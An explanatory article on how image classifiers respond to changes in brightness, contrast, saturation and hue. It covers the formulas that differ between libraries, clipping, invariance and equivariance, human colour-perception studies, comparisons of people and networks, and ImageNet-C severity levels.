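# Invariance of image classifiers to changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue

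## The four image changes and what invariance to them means

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. People still recognise a dog when it looks pale at noon, orange at dusk or slightly green on a cheap screen, but a classifier may not. One example is AlexNet, the neural network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition made networks of its kind the standard tool. Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues showed in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures* (2023) that AlexNet can name a photograph correctly and then misname it after a modest shift in all its hues. Colour probably contributes to ordinary mistakes too. *The Confusion is Real* (2026), a study of which classes networks mix up, reports an especially strong confusion of maple trees with oaks and gives a seasonal, colour-driven bias in the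 pictures as the likely cause.

The four image changes that matter most in practice are making a picture brighter or darker, raising or lowering its contrast, making it greyer or more vivid (saturation), and rotating its colours around the colour wheel (hue). A classifier is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its answer.

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each represented by three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. A typical network takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. It passes them through many layers of multiplications and additions to produce a score for each class on its list, and chooses the class with the highest score. Training sets the multipliers, called weights. After each small batch of labelled pictures, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would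 have raised the score of the right class relative to the others. Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered test pictures that were not used in training. The usual dataset is the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The subset has 1,281,167 pictures for training and 50,000 for validation.

Nothing in this procedure accounts for the fact that light and colour are often irrelevant to the correct label. A change to the pixels changes all thousand scores, and the predicted label changes as soon as another class has the highest score. If "maple" scores only slightly higher than "oak", a very small change to the pixels can be enough.

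### Four formulas

The four changes are photometric, meaning that they alter pixel values without moving the pixels. Geometric changes, such as flips, rotations and shifts, move pixels instead. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*. The difference matters for network design. A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole picture, so an object that moves left produces the same responses, shifted left. An ordinary convolution doesn't provide similar consistency when an object changes from red to blue.

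torchvision, the image library that accompanies the PyTorch framework, computes the four changes in a short file of code, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*. In the formulas below, x is one channel value of one pixel, x′ is its new value, and f is a factor of zero or more, with f = 1 leaving the picture alone.

- Brightness: x′ = f·x.
- Contrast: x′ = f·x + (1 − f)·m, where m is the average grey level of the whole picture.
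- Saturation: x′ = f·x + (1 − f)·g, where g is the grey level of that one pixel.
- Hue: h′ = h + d, wrapping round after a full turn, where h is the pixel's angle on the colour wheel and d is the size of the turn.

The grey level in the second and third formulas is a weighted sum, 0.2989·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B, also known as luma. Green has the largest weight because the eye responds most strongly to it. The contrast formula can be rewritten as x′ = m + f·(x − m), which moves each value closer to the average m or further from it without crossing it. At f = 0 the picture is a uniform grey. Saturation works the same way, except that each pixel moves relative to its own grey level, so f = 0 gives a black-and-white photograph.

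Hue changes use the HSV system, which describes colour by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Value is the largest of the three RGB channels. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest channels, divided by the largest. Hue is the angle on a wheel with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. For a pixel whose largest channel is red, it equals 60·(G − B)/(largest − smallest). To change an image's hue, the software converts each pixel to HSV, adds the same angle to every hue, and converts back.

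### One pixel, worked through

The brownish orange RGB (200, 100, 50) has a value of 200. Its largest and smallest channels differ by 150, so its saturation is 150/200 = 0.75. Its hue is 60 · 50/150 = 20 degrees. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees, to 140, while keeping value and saturation the same gives (50, 200, 100), a strong green.

The turn changes only the hue in HSV, but it also raises the luma from about 124 (0.2989·200 + 0.587·100 + 0.114·50) to about 144, because the largest value is now in the green channel, which has the largest weight. A second turn of 120 degrees gives the violet (100, 50, 200), with a luma of 82. An HSV hue shift therefore also changes how light things look, by different amounts for different colours, so a classifier that fails after one may be reacting to the altered pattern of light and dark as well as to the new colours.

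*LucidPPN* (2024), a paper on interpretable classifiers, corrects for this change in luminosity. After rotating the hue, its method multiplies each pixel's three channels by a single factor that restores its original luminosity. For the green pixel that factor is about 0.86, which gives (43, 173, 86). For the violet pixel it is about 1.51, which would require a blue value of 303. Ordinary image files store values only up to 255, so the correction cannot be exact for every pixel.

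### One word, several definitions

The formulas above are one convention among several. Another library, Kornia, has two functions each for brightness, contrast and saturation, listed in its *Adjustment* documentation. One of each pair matches the Python imaging library PIL, as torchvision does, and the other, the "direct" one, uses a different formula. The table applies both to the orange pixel, assuming the picture's average grey level is 120.

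| Change and factor | torchvision | Direct function in Kornia |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.5 | multiplies: (100, 50, 25) | adds half the full scale: (255, 228, 178) |
| Contrast, 0.5 | moves towards the average: (160, 110, 85) | multiplies: (100, 50, 25) |
| Saturation, 0.5 | moves towards the pixel's grey: (162, 112, 87) | halves the HSV saturation: (200, 150, 125) |
| Hue, 1/3 | a third of a full turn: (50, 200, 100) | a third of a radian, 19 degrees: (200, 148, 50) |

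With the same factor, one library darkens the pixel and the other turns it almost white. Kornia's direct contrast function does what torchvision calls brightness. The difference in the saturation row is less obvious and perhaps more misleading. torchvision's version keeps the luma at 124, while halving the HSV saturation raises it to 162, so a desaturation test that uses the HSV formula is partly a test of brightening. At a factor of zero, torchvision gives a grey of 124 and the HSV formula gives a grey of 200.

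*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), an early study of pictures recoloured to fool a classifier, adds a constant to the HSV saturation of every pixel instead of multiplying it, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Unlike multiplying, adding a positive constant gives colour to grey pixels, which have a saturation of zero. A grey has no hue of its own, so the colour depends on the hue value the software stores for it. PyTorch's code stores 0, which is red.

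Published formulas also need checking. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives contrast as I′ = I × c and brightness as I′ = I + b, with b drawn at random between 0.3 and 1.7. That range is centred on 1, the neutral value for a multiplier. Adding b would wash out nearly everything on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 and make no visible difference on a scale of 0 to 255, so the software probably multiplied by b instead. Two studies that both report a brightness change of 0.5 may therefore have tested quite different images, and a reader has to find the formula each one used before comparing the numbers.

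A hue shift can also be defined as a rotation in RGB space. If the three channels are the axes of a cube, with black at one corner, white at the opposite corner and the greys along the diagonal between them, the shift is a rotation about that diagonal. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write it as a rotation matrix, and the hue operator in DALI, NVIDIA's library for preparing training images, uses a similar linear approximation for speed. At 120 degrees the rotation moves each channel's value to the next channel, which matches the HSV version exactly, but at angles in between the two differ. At 60 degrees, the HSV version takes the orange pixel to (150, 200, 50), while the rotation takes it to about (133, 183, 33). The rotation can also move a colour outside the cube. At 60 degrees it takes pure red, (255, 0, 0), to (170, 170, −85),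 and the software has to bring the negative value back into the range a screen can show.

### Clipping

The same limit applies to the other changes. Brightening the orange pixel by a factor of 1.5 would give (300, 150, 75), but a channel can't exceed 255, so the software clips the result to (255, 150, 75).

Raising the brightness here also changes the pixel's colour. The hue moves from 20 to 25 degrees and the saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.71. With a large enough factor, all three channels reach 255 and the pixel becomes plain white.

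Clipping also loses information. A slightly different pixel, (180, 100, 50), becomes (255, 150, 75) too. At a factor of 1.5, every channel value of 170 or more becomes 255, and no later step can recover the original value. Darkening the picture by the same proportion returns (170, 100, 50) for both pixels. Brightening a photograph of a cloudy sky this way may permanently erase the clouds. Raising the contrast clips at both ends. With an average grey of 120 and a factor of 2, the orange pixel's red goes above 255 and its blue falls below 0. Some of Kornia's functions let the user switch clipping off, which keeps the original values recoverable, but an ordinary image file can't store the result.

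A strong brightness change makes an image lighter or darker, which a classifier should tolerate, but it also erases detail that may be needed to identify the object. If people can no longer name the object either, a wrong answer from the classifier is not evidence that it is too sensitive to brightness.

### A hue shift is not a change of light

Coloured light, such as that from a sunset or a fluorescent tube, changes an image differently from a hue shift. A camera's red reading depends on how much red light falls on a surface and how much of it the surface reflects, and the same holds for green and blue. A new light source therefore multiplies each channel by roughly its own constant across the scene. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) uses this idea to alter training pictures. It samples a light colour from those a glowing body takes on at different temperatures, scales the three channels to match,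 and then varies brightness and contrast.

Suppose the light turns bluer, multiplying red by 0.8, green by 1 and blue by 1.2. The comparison below shows how this change and a digital hue shift of 20 degrees each affect four pixels.

| Pixel | Hue before | Hue in bluer light | Hue after a 20-degree shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (200, 100, 50) | 20° | 24° | 40° |
| Green (100, 200, 50) | 100° | 111° | 120° |
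| Pink (200, 50, 100) | 340° | 322° | 0° |
| Grey (200, 200, 200) | none | 210°, a pale blue | none |

The hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle and leaves greys unchanged. The bluer light rotates orange slightly, green more, and pink in the opposite direction, and it tints the grey wall. The tint on neutral surfaces is a clue to the colour of the light, and people largely discount such colour casts, an ability psychologists call colour constancy. A hue shift gives no such clue, because it can turn a lawn purple while white paper stays white, which no lamp does. A classifier may therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Hue shifts are more like a change of paint than a change of lamp, and they are a fair test for classes whose objects come in many colours, such as cars.

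### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for a picture, T for one of the four changes at a given strength, Tx for the changed picture and F(x) for the label that the classifier gives. The classifier is invariant to T if

F(Tx) = F(x) for every picture x.

This condition applies only to the predicted label, so the class scores may change as long as the same class scores highest. A stricter version requires the scores, or the features inside the network, to stay the same. Lengyel and colleagues state this version for a layer Φ as Φ(Tx) = Φ(x) for every change T in a family.

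A claim of invariance is useful only if it gives a range, such as brightness factors from 0.7 to 1.3 or hue turns of up to 30 degrees. A brightness factor of zero turns every picture black, so a classifier that is invariant to it must give all pictures the same label. A saturation factor of zero turns every picture into a black-and-white copy. If F always gives a picture and its black-and-white copy the same label, then any two pictures with the same black-and-white copy get the same label, and F makes no use of colour.

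Equivariance is a weaker demand on the inside of the network. The features may change, but only in a known and orderly way:

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x),

where T′ is a fixed operation on the features that corresponds to T on the picture. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. Suppose a network keeps three copies of a filter, one tuned to a red shape, one to the same shape in green and one to the same shape in blue, and suppose a red object produces the responses (9, 2, 1). Turn the picture's hue by 120 degrees and the object is green. The responses become (1, 9, 2): the same three numbers, moved along by one place. The network has recognised one shape and still holds a record of its colour. If a later layer keeps only the largest of the three numbers, it gets 9 in both cases, and from that point on the network is invariant. This is a convenient property of equivariant features, since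 the designer can decide how late to throw the colour away, or whether to do so at all.

The formulas are exact only when a change can be undone and two such changes in a row equal a third. Without clipping, hue rotations meet both conditions, so they form a group, the structure on which Lengyel and colleagues build their layers. Clipping breaks this for brightness because it can make two different images identical, so the originals cannot be recovered. It also affects hue when a rotation moves colours outside the RGB cube, and Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivariance is then only approximate. Rotations of 120 degrees avoid the problem because they only swap channel values.

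### Too much invariance

Whether a classifier should ignore a change depends on the labels. A yellow car recolored green is still a car, but a lemon recolored green may need a different label if the classes include both lemons and limes.

Hosseini and Poovendran give a formal statement of the familiar failure. Let Ω(x) be what a person sees in the picture. Their recoloured pictures x* satisfy

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

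The person's answer stays the same and the classifier's moves. Excessive invariance is the mirror image:

Ω(x*) ≠ Ω(x) and F(x*) = F(x).

An invariant classifier fails when the change alters the correct label, because its answer stays the same. Lengyel and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and had networks classify them by both digit and colour, giving 30 classes. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees turns a red 4 into a green 4, which is a different class. A network given only grey versions of the pictures reached an average accuracy of 24%, and one that discarded colour near its output reached 29%. Neither could have done much better, because with equal numbers of each class in the test, a network that identifies every digit correctly but guesses the colour is right one time in three. The equivariant network, which kept the colour information, reached 91%.

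That task was artificial, but the same failure also occurs in robots built for practical work. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) examines robots that follow spoken or written instructions and lose the ability to tell colours apart when they are made robust to lighting. A robot told to pick up the red block rather than the green one must be able to distinguish the two. The paper's remedy is to vary brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness widely in training and leave hue unchanged.

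### A stable answer and a correct one

The condition F(Tx) = F(x) doesn't depend on the correct label. A classifier that calls every picture "dog" meets it at every strength of every change, but is right only one time in a thousand on a balanced test with 1,000 classes. Mertens and colleagues therefore measured prediction agreement separately from accuracy on the changed pictures. Prediction agreement is the share of pictures whose predicted label is the same before and after the change, whether or not the label is right.

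A classifier's accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. Suppose a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 test pictures right. After a hue shift, 80 right answers become wrong, 60 wrong answers become right, and 90 wrong answers become different wrong answers. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%, but agreement, the share of pictures that get the same answer before and after the shift, is 77%. Accuracy can never change by more than the share of answers that change, here 23%, because an answer that stays the same stays right or wrong.

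Agreement also has the practical advantage of needing no labels, so a tester can measure it on any set of photographs. De Silva and colleagues use this approach for image search. Their test alters a query picture in a way that should preserve its category and counts a fault whenever the system returns something from another category. Both measurements rely on the change leaving the correct label the same. When it does not, agreement rewards excessive invariance. In the coloured-digit task, for example, a network that gave the red 4 and the green 4 the same label would score as perfectly stable.

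## What people ignore and what they notice

Most work on photometric changes starts from the view that a classifier ought to ignore them. The argument behind that view has four lines:

1. The change leaves the object the same.
2. People who see the changed picture still give it the same label.
3. The classifier's job is to give the labels that people give.
4. Therefore the classifier's answer should not change.

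The conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1 explains why people would keep the label, and it lets a tester reuse a photograph's label on a darkened copy without asking anyone. The argument covers only pictures that the classifier already labels correctly. It gives no reason for the classifier to repeat a mistake, although prediction agreement counts a repeated mistake as a success.

### Whether the object stays the same

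Changing the lighting doesn't change the object in a scene, but editing a photograph can produce a picture of something else. A ripe tomato looks unripe if its hue is shifted from red to green. The label "tomato" still fits, but "ripe tomato" doesn't, so whether the edit breaks line 1 depends on the labels. Similarly, "traffic light" fits a signal of any hue, but if the labels are "stop" and "go", a hue rotation of 120 degrees that turns red to green changes the correct label, judging by color. A person might go by the position of the lit lamp instead, since red is normally at the top. The two clues then conflict, and the edited picture may have no correct label.

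Changes in brightness and contrast seldom make one kind of object look like another. They are a problem for line 2 because a strong enough change leaves people unable to recognize the object.

### Coloured light and colour constancy

Colour constancy is the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights. Psychologists score it from 0%, for someone who matches the light reaching the eye, to 100%, for someone who matches the surface. Laboratory scores have ranged from 15% to 80%, which is hard to reconcile with everyday life, where a green shirt looks green both indoors and outdoors.

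Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, used a more natural task. Sixteen members of a psychology department handed over familiar objects of their own, such as a sweater. Each person then sat in a furnished room lit only by daylight from the window, either plain or through one of four coloured filters. After at least two minutes in that light, they looked through 1,600 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples, and picked the one that matched the absent object from memory. The researchers treated the choice under plain daylight as the correct answer. Under the coloured lights, participants picked exactly the same hue, out of 40, in 35% of cases, and the same or a neighbouring hue in 95%, which is about as accurate as memory for colour allows.

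Gegenfurtner and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier results to method. Many earlier experiments simulated two lights on one monitor and asked people to match flat patches across them. In that set-up, the eye can't adapt fully to either light, and contrast with neighbouring patches is almost the only clue left.

Looking at a tinted photograph is more like the monitor task than the office, because the viewer's eyes adapt to the room and the tint covers only a small rectangle in it. A classifier receives only that rectangle. People's near-perfect color constancy in real rooms is therefore a poor guide to how well people or classifiers should cope with a tinted image file. In 2015, some viewers saw the dress in a single photograph as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold.

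Constancy also concerns the colour people see, but people can often name an object even when they get its colour wrong. Someone who sees a green shirt as grey will still call it a shirt.

### Objects with a colour of their own

That ceases to be true when colour helps to identify the object. People remember a typical colour for many familiar things, which psychologists call a memory colour. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, which presents a dataset of word–colour associations, traces the idea to Ewald Hering, who proposed that people see familiar objects through the "spectacles" of such memories. When people in one experiment adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey, they tended to make it slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow that memory had added. Memory colours also seem to help with colour constancy. A yellow banana gives a clue to the colour of the light, and people's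 constancy is worse when the banana in a scene is purple.

To measure how strongly objects are associated with particular colours, Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, gave 30 students 48 object names and ten seconds per name to write down three visual features. They then asked for each object's typical colour. An object counted as highly colour-diagnostic if students often listed a colour first and at least 80% agreed on its typical colour. The top twelve were taxi, fire engine, lemon, lime, radish, banana, lettuce, broccoli, stop sign, corn, carrot and brick.

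All 30 students said that a table is typically brown, but none of them put brown first when describing one. Brown isn't much help in telling a table from a chair, whereas yellow helps to tell a banana from other fruit. A colour is useful for recognition when it separates an object from its likely alternatives, so the same colour can matter in one list of classes and be useless in another.

Tanaka and Presnell then measured how fast people recognised these objects. In one of their experiments, 30 people read a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Each picture had the right colours, no colour, or a wrong colour such as blue for a banana.

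| Objects | Right colour | Grey | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-diagnostic (banana, fire engine) | 612 ms | 667 ms | 718 ms |
| Not colour-diagnostic (lamp, chair) | 630 ms | 635 ms | 662 ms |

A wrong colour slowed people by 106 milliseconds, or about 17%, on the colour-diagnostic objects. The differences in the second row were too small to be reliable. Errors were rare throughout, rising from 2% with the right colours to 5% with wrong ones. The task probably overstates how well people recognise wrongly coloured objects, because they had just read the object's name and only needed to confirm it.

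Earlier studies had disagreed about whether colour affects recognition, and Tanaka and Presnell attributed this to the choice of objects. One influential study had counted forks and nails as colour-diagnostic because people agree on their typical colour. A later meta-analysis, *The role of color in object recognition*, pooled 35 experiments with 1,535 participants and largely supported their explanation. The overall effect of colour, measured by d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.28. It was 0.43 for colour-diagnostic objects and 0.18 for the others, which was only marginally significant. Priming experiments, in which a flash of colour precedes the picture, are consistent with this, though they cover few objects. In *The Color “Fruit”*, yellow was the best prime for bananas and lemons, and orange for oranges.

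### Experts and novices

Bird species are a harder test, since many share nearly the same shape. *The role of color in expert object recognition* (Hagen, Vuong and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 experienced birdwatchers with 15 novices on eight common North American birds, including the cardinal and the robin. Participants saw each bird in its natural colours, in grey, and in false colours made by flipping or swapping the image's colour axes. These false colours left lightness almost unchanged, which an HSV hue shift does not.

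| Group | Natural colours | Grey | False colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 99.6%, 819 ms | 98.7%, 878 ms | 99.0%, 858 ms |
| Novices | 91.7%, 1,060 ms | 86.2%, 1,051 ms | 88.0%, 1,092 ms |

The novices became less accurate, while the experts stayed accurate but answered more slowly. Even the fastest quarter of the experts' answers were slower, so they seem to use colour automatically. In a second experiment, the experts had to tell apart similar species, such as the Nashville warbler and Wilson's warbler. They took over 100 milliseconds longer without natural colours, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (about 93%, compared with 95.2% with natural colours).

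People still used the same names for birds when the colours were wrong, but this supports line 2 less than it first seems to. Hagen and colleagues had told participants in advance that some birds would appear in false colours and that they should disregard colour. Someone who came across a green cardinal without warning might reasonably decide that it was another bird. The argument for invariance depends on whether people would ignore colour without being asked to, which the experiment did not test.

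The birds raise a problem for line 3 as well, because it is unclear whose labels a classifier should reproduce. ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog, but most people would label a picture from any of them "dog". Labels as fine as ImageNet's have to come from experts, and the experts in this study relied on colour from their first glance.

### Keeping the name while noticing the change

People also notice many changes that don't affect how they label an image. Human vision can detect contrasts smaller than the step between neighbouring values in an ordinary 8-bit image, so *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025), which compared 45 vision models with human data, had to use fractional pixel values as model inputs. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* reviews evidence that oddly coloured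 objects draw attention in a scene and that people are slower to name them.

People's labels are roughly invariant to many of these changes, but people still notice the changes. A person who sees a blue banana can say both that it is a banana and that it is blue. This makes people more like an equivariant network than like one that removes colour at its input. Line 4 of the argument is only about the label, so it gives no reason for the features inside a classifier to stay the same.

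### People and networks on the same pictures

To find out whether networks fall short of people, researchers have given both the same pictures. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for most later experiments. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed at once by 200 milliseconds of patterned noise. The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair, car or knife.

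In the colour experiment, three people each saw 1,280 photographs, half of them in grey. Their accuracy was 1.88 percentage points lower on the grey ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, three standard networks of the time, lost 4.81 points on average. The human figure is only a rough estimate, because there were three participants and they differed in how well they coped with grey.

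In a test of contrast, five people classified pictures at eight levels from 100% down to 1%. At full contrast, the people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 all scored between about 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, the accuracy of AlexNet and GoogLeNet dropped faster than people's, while VGG-16's dropped at roughly the same rate. The networks' wrong answers also became concentrated in a few categories, whereas people's guesses stayed fairly evenly spread. At 1% contrast, people were at chance, one in sixteen, while VGG-16 still got 17.5% right. People don't give stable labels at that level for a classifier to reproduce, so the argument for invariance no longer applies.

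*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) was a much larger follow-up, with twelve kinds of image change and 82,880 trials. It tested a newer network, ResNet-152, alongside GoogLeNet and VGG-19. One change replaced each colour with its opponent, so red became green and blue became yellow. The networks did about as well as people on grey pictures and on opponent colours. People did slightly better at low contrast, and their lead was larger on noise, blur and rotation.

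The choice of categories probably helped the networks. To compare them with people, the researchers added up each network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes within an everyday category. A network that mistakes one breed of dog for another after a colour change is therefore still marked correct for "dog", as is a person who never knew the breed. The 16 categories also include none of Tanaka and Presnell's twelve colour-diagnostic objects, and three of them (dog, chair and bird) are on their list of objects that depend least on colour. Both networks and people might have performed differently on lemons and limes.

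### A much larger gap

*Seeing eye-to-eye?* (Van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) found a gap between people and networks many times as large. People and three networks pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) learned to classify gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, gibbons, spider monkeys, baboons and ring-tailed lemurs from the same 105 pictures. The colour test laid pure red, green or blue over the whole picture at full strength. Accuracy fell by 8.09% for the 63 people in the analysis and by 39.68% for the networks.

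| | Natural pictures | Colour overlay |
|---|---|---|
| People (median) | 85.71% | 80.95% |
| AlexNet | 76.19% | 38.10% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.95% | 52.38% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.19% | 23.81% |

Guessing would give about 14%, so ResNet-50 was not far above chance.

The kind of change probably explains much of the difference from the Tübingen results. Turning a picture grey removes its colours but leaves its light and dark areas in place, and a network's training images will have included some grey objects and grey photographs. A full overlay of pure green, by contrast, gives every part of the picture a strong colour that is wrong for the object. When van Dyck and Gruber ran the networks without the extra training on primates, the networks tended to classify the alteration itself as an object, labelling green pictures "cucumber".

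The task was also harder. Telling a chimpanzee from a gorilla takes finer detail than telling a dog from a car, and coat colour helps identify some of these species, most obviously the orangutan. The networks had 15 pictures per class to learn from, compared with more than a thousand for a typical ImageNet category. People could look at each picture for as long as they liked, without the 200-millisecond limit that Geirhos and colleagues imposed, and could draw on a lifetime of seeing things in unusual light.

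The overlay test used only 21 pictures, three per class, so each picture was worth 4.76 percentage points. Some of the fall could reflect harder photographs, because the baseline came from 21 different pictures, which were also used to decide when to stop training the networks. The three networks lost between 29 and 52 points each, and their average would change a good deal if one were replaced with another network. With only three networks, the fall did not reach statistical significance. The size of the gap between people and networks is therefore very uncertain, but there is little doubt about its direction, since even GoogLeNet, the best of the three, got 11 of the 21 tinted pictures right, while the median person got 17.

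Networks of that generation did nearly as well as people when colour disappeared or changed and the choice was between very different objects, but much worse when a strong tint covered the picture and the choice was between similar animals. Neither result gives a general figure for how much worse networks are than people at ignoring colour.

### Newer and larger models

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the laboratory tests on coarse categories with 90 people and 52 models, using 17 sets of altered pictures. The leading models were now more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including greyscale, false colour and low contrast. More training data helped most, and models trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than the same designs trained on the usual 1.2 million. Models whose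 training included random colour distortion did unusually well at low contrast.

People might have done better, though, if they had seen each picture for longer than 200 milliseconds. The models with very large training sets had probably already seen many grey and washed-out photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web-scale collections, also includes tests on people, run by the same laboratory.

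Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models give the same answers. The 2021 study therefore measured error consistency, which is the extent to which two observers get the same individual pictures right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If a person and a model are each right on 95% of pictures and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of pictures. If they never miss the same picture, they still agree on 90%, but their consistency is about −0.05. If they miss exactly the same pictures, their consistency is 1. On the 12 sets where models beat people, including those for colour and contrast, the more accurate models were no more consistent with people than the less accurate ones. A model can thus match people's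 overall score on grey pictures while failing on pictures that people find easy. This is a shortfall for line 3 of the argument, because a classifier whose job is to give people's labels has to match them on each picture.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, ran a larger study whose results were more favourable to people. They recruited 7,718 people online and tested 14 changes, three of which were brightness, colour jitter, and a joint shift of hue, saturation and value. They kept the 16 categories, the 200-millisecond viewing time and the noise mask, but measured the strength of each change differently. Because the same brightening factor can wash out a bright picture and improve a dark one, they graded each altered picture by how much visual information it had lost, from 0 for an untouched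 picture to 1 for a completely ruined one.

They then drew one accuracy curve for people and one for each model across that range. To calculate their human-relative index, they took the area between the two curves where the human curve is higher, divided it by the total area under the human curve, and subtracted the result from 1. If people average 80% accuracy over the range and their lead over the model averages 20 points (counting the lead as zero wherever the model is ahead), the index is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. A model that was ahead of people everywhere would score 1. No model matched people over the entire range, though some were slightly ahead at particular strengths. The models included CLIP and DINOv2, a large network trained without labels.

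The two findings are compatible, because a model can beat people on average over a few fixed strengths of a change and still do worse than them at some points on a continuous scale. Uncontrolled screens and distracted participants can't explain the human lead, since they would lower people's scores. The mix of changes may explain part of it, because ten of the 14 were noise or blur, where people have long had the advantage. The overall result is therefore weaker evidence about brightness and hue than about noise and blur.

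Recent work has begun to compare how people and models represent colour, apart from how well they name objects. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) examines the part of a model that turns a picture into features. People can't tell a reference colour from the colours in a small region around it, and the paper measures how far that region overlaps with the colours to which the model gives similar features. It also cites an earlier study that compared 16 networks with people's judgements of how alike 93 colours are. Only the CLIP models matched the fine structure of those judgements.

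People and models can also be compared on their memory colours. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) gave models that link pictures with text a task from a board game, in which players match a word to a square on a grid of colours. People agreed closely on where "banana" and "apple" belong. The better-aligned models put "banana" in yellow, as people did, and also did well on "pumpkin" and "pig". For "apple", where people chose red, models defaulted to one blue square, which they also chose for "toad" and "axolotl". The task tests the link between words and colours, so a model that fails it may still recognise a photographed apple. But without a reliable memory colour for apples, the model has less information for judging whether an odd colour comes from the fruit or the light.

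## How sensitivity is measured with graded changes

A classifier's sensitivity to a photometric change depends on how strong the change is, so a useful test covers a range of strengths. The tester chooses one change and its exact formula, sets a scale from no change to a strong one, and applies every strength to the same pictures so that harder pictures can't cause a drop in the results. Plotting accuracy or prediction agreement against strength gives the response curve.

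The invented error rates below show why one strength isn't enough.

| Error rate, % (invented) | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 40 | 44 | 50 | 58 | 68 | 80 |
| Network A | 20 | 24 | 30 | 40 | 54 | 72 |
| Network B | 36 | 38 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 55 |

Network A leads by 14 points at level 1 and network B leads by 17 at level 5, so a test at only one level can give a misleading comparison. The two curves cross between levels 3 and 4. Network A suits a camera whose images mostly have mild changes, and network B suits one whose images often have extreme changes.

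Errors don't have to grow steadily as an image change gets stronger. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, the average error grew at every step for all 23 image changes, but individual pictures and models can differ from the average. A photograph of a dim room may become easier to recognise when brightened slightly and harder when brightened a lot. With hue, the error must eventually return to its starting value, because a full turn of the colour wheel restores the original picture.

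### The five levels of ImageNet-C

The best-known graded test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, to ImageNet's validation images at five severity levels each, giving 75 altered copies of the set. Most of the 15 are kinds of noise, blur, weather or digital distortion, and only brightness and contrast are among the four changes discussed here. Saturation is in a separate group of four corruptions meant for tuning a method before the main test. Networks may not train on the test corruptions, since the aim is to measure how they handle changes they haven't seen.

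YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, lists the strengths. Pixel values and saturations in the table run from 0 to 1, and the code clips results to that range.

| Severity | Brightness: amount added to HSV value | Contrast: factor | Saturation: factor and amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | × 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | × 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | × 2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | × 5, + 0.1 |
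| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | × 20, + 0.2 |

The orange pixel from earlier, (200, 100, 50), becomes (226, 113, 56) at brightness level 1 and (251, 126, 63) at level 2. At levels 3, 4 and 5 it is (255, 128, 64), because its value has reached the maximum. How much a picture changes between levels therefore depends on its original brightness. At level 5, black turns mid-grey, and every pixel whose largest channel was above the middle of the range reaches full value.

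Even level 1 of the contrast change removes 60% of the contrast, and level 5 squeezes a picture that used the full range from 0 to 255 into a band about 13 values wide. The code moves each channel towards its own average, so the picture fades towards its average colour, whereas torchvision's version fades it towards grey.

Colours fade at saturation levels 1 and 2 and become more vivid at levels 3 to 5, so the five levels don't form a single scale. A curve drawn through all five joins two opposite changes, so it wouldn't be odd for a network to do worse at level 2 than at level 3.

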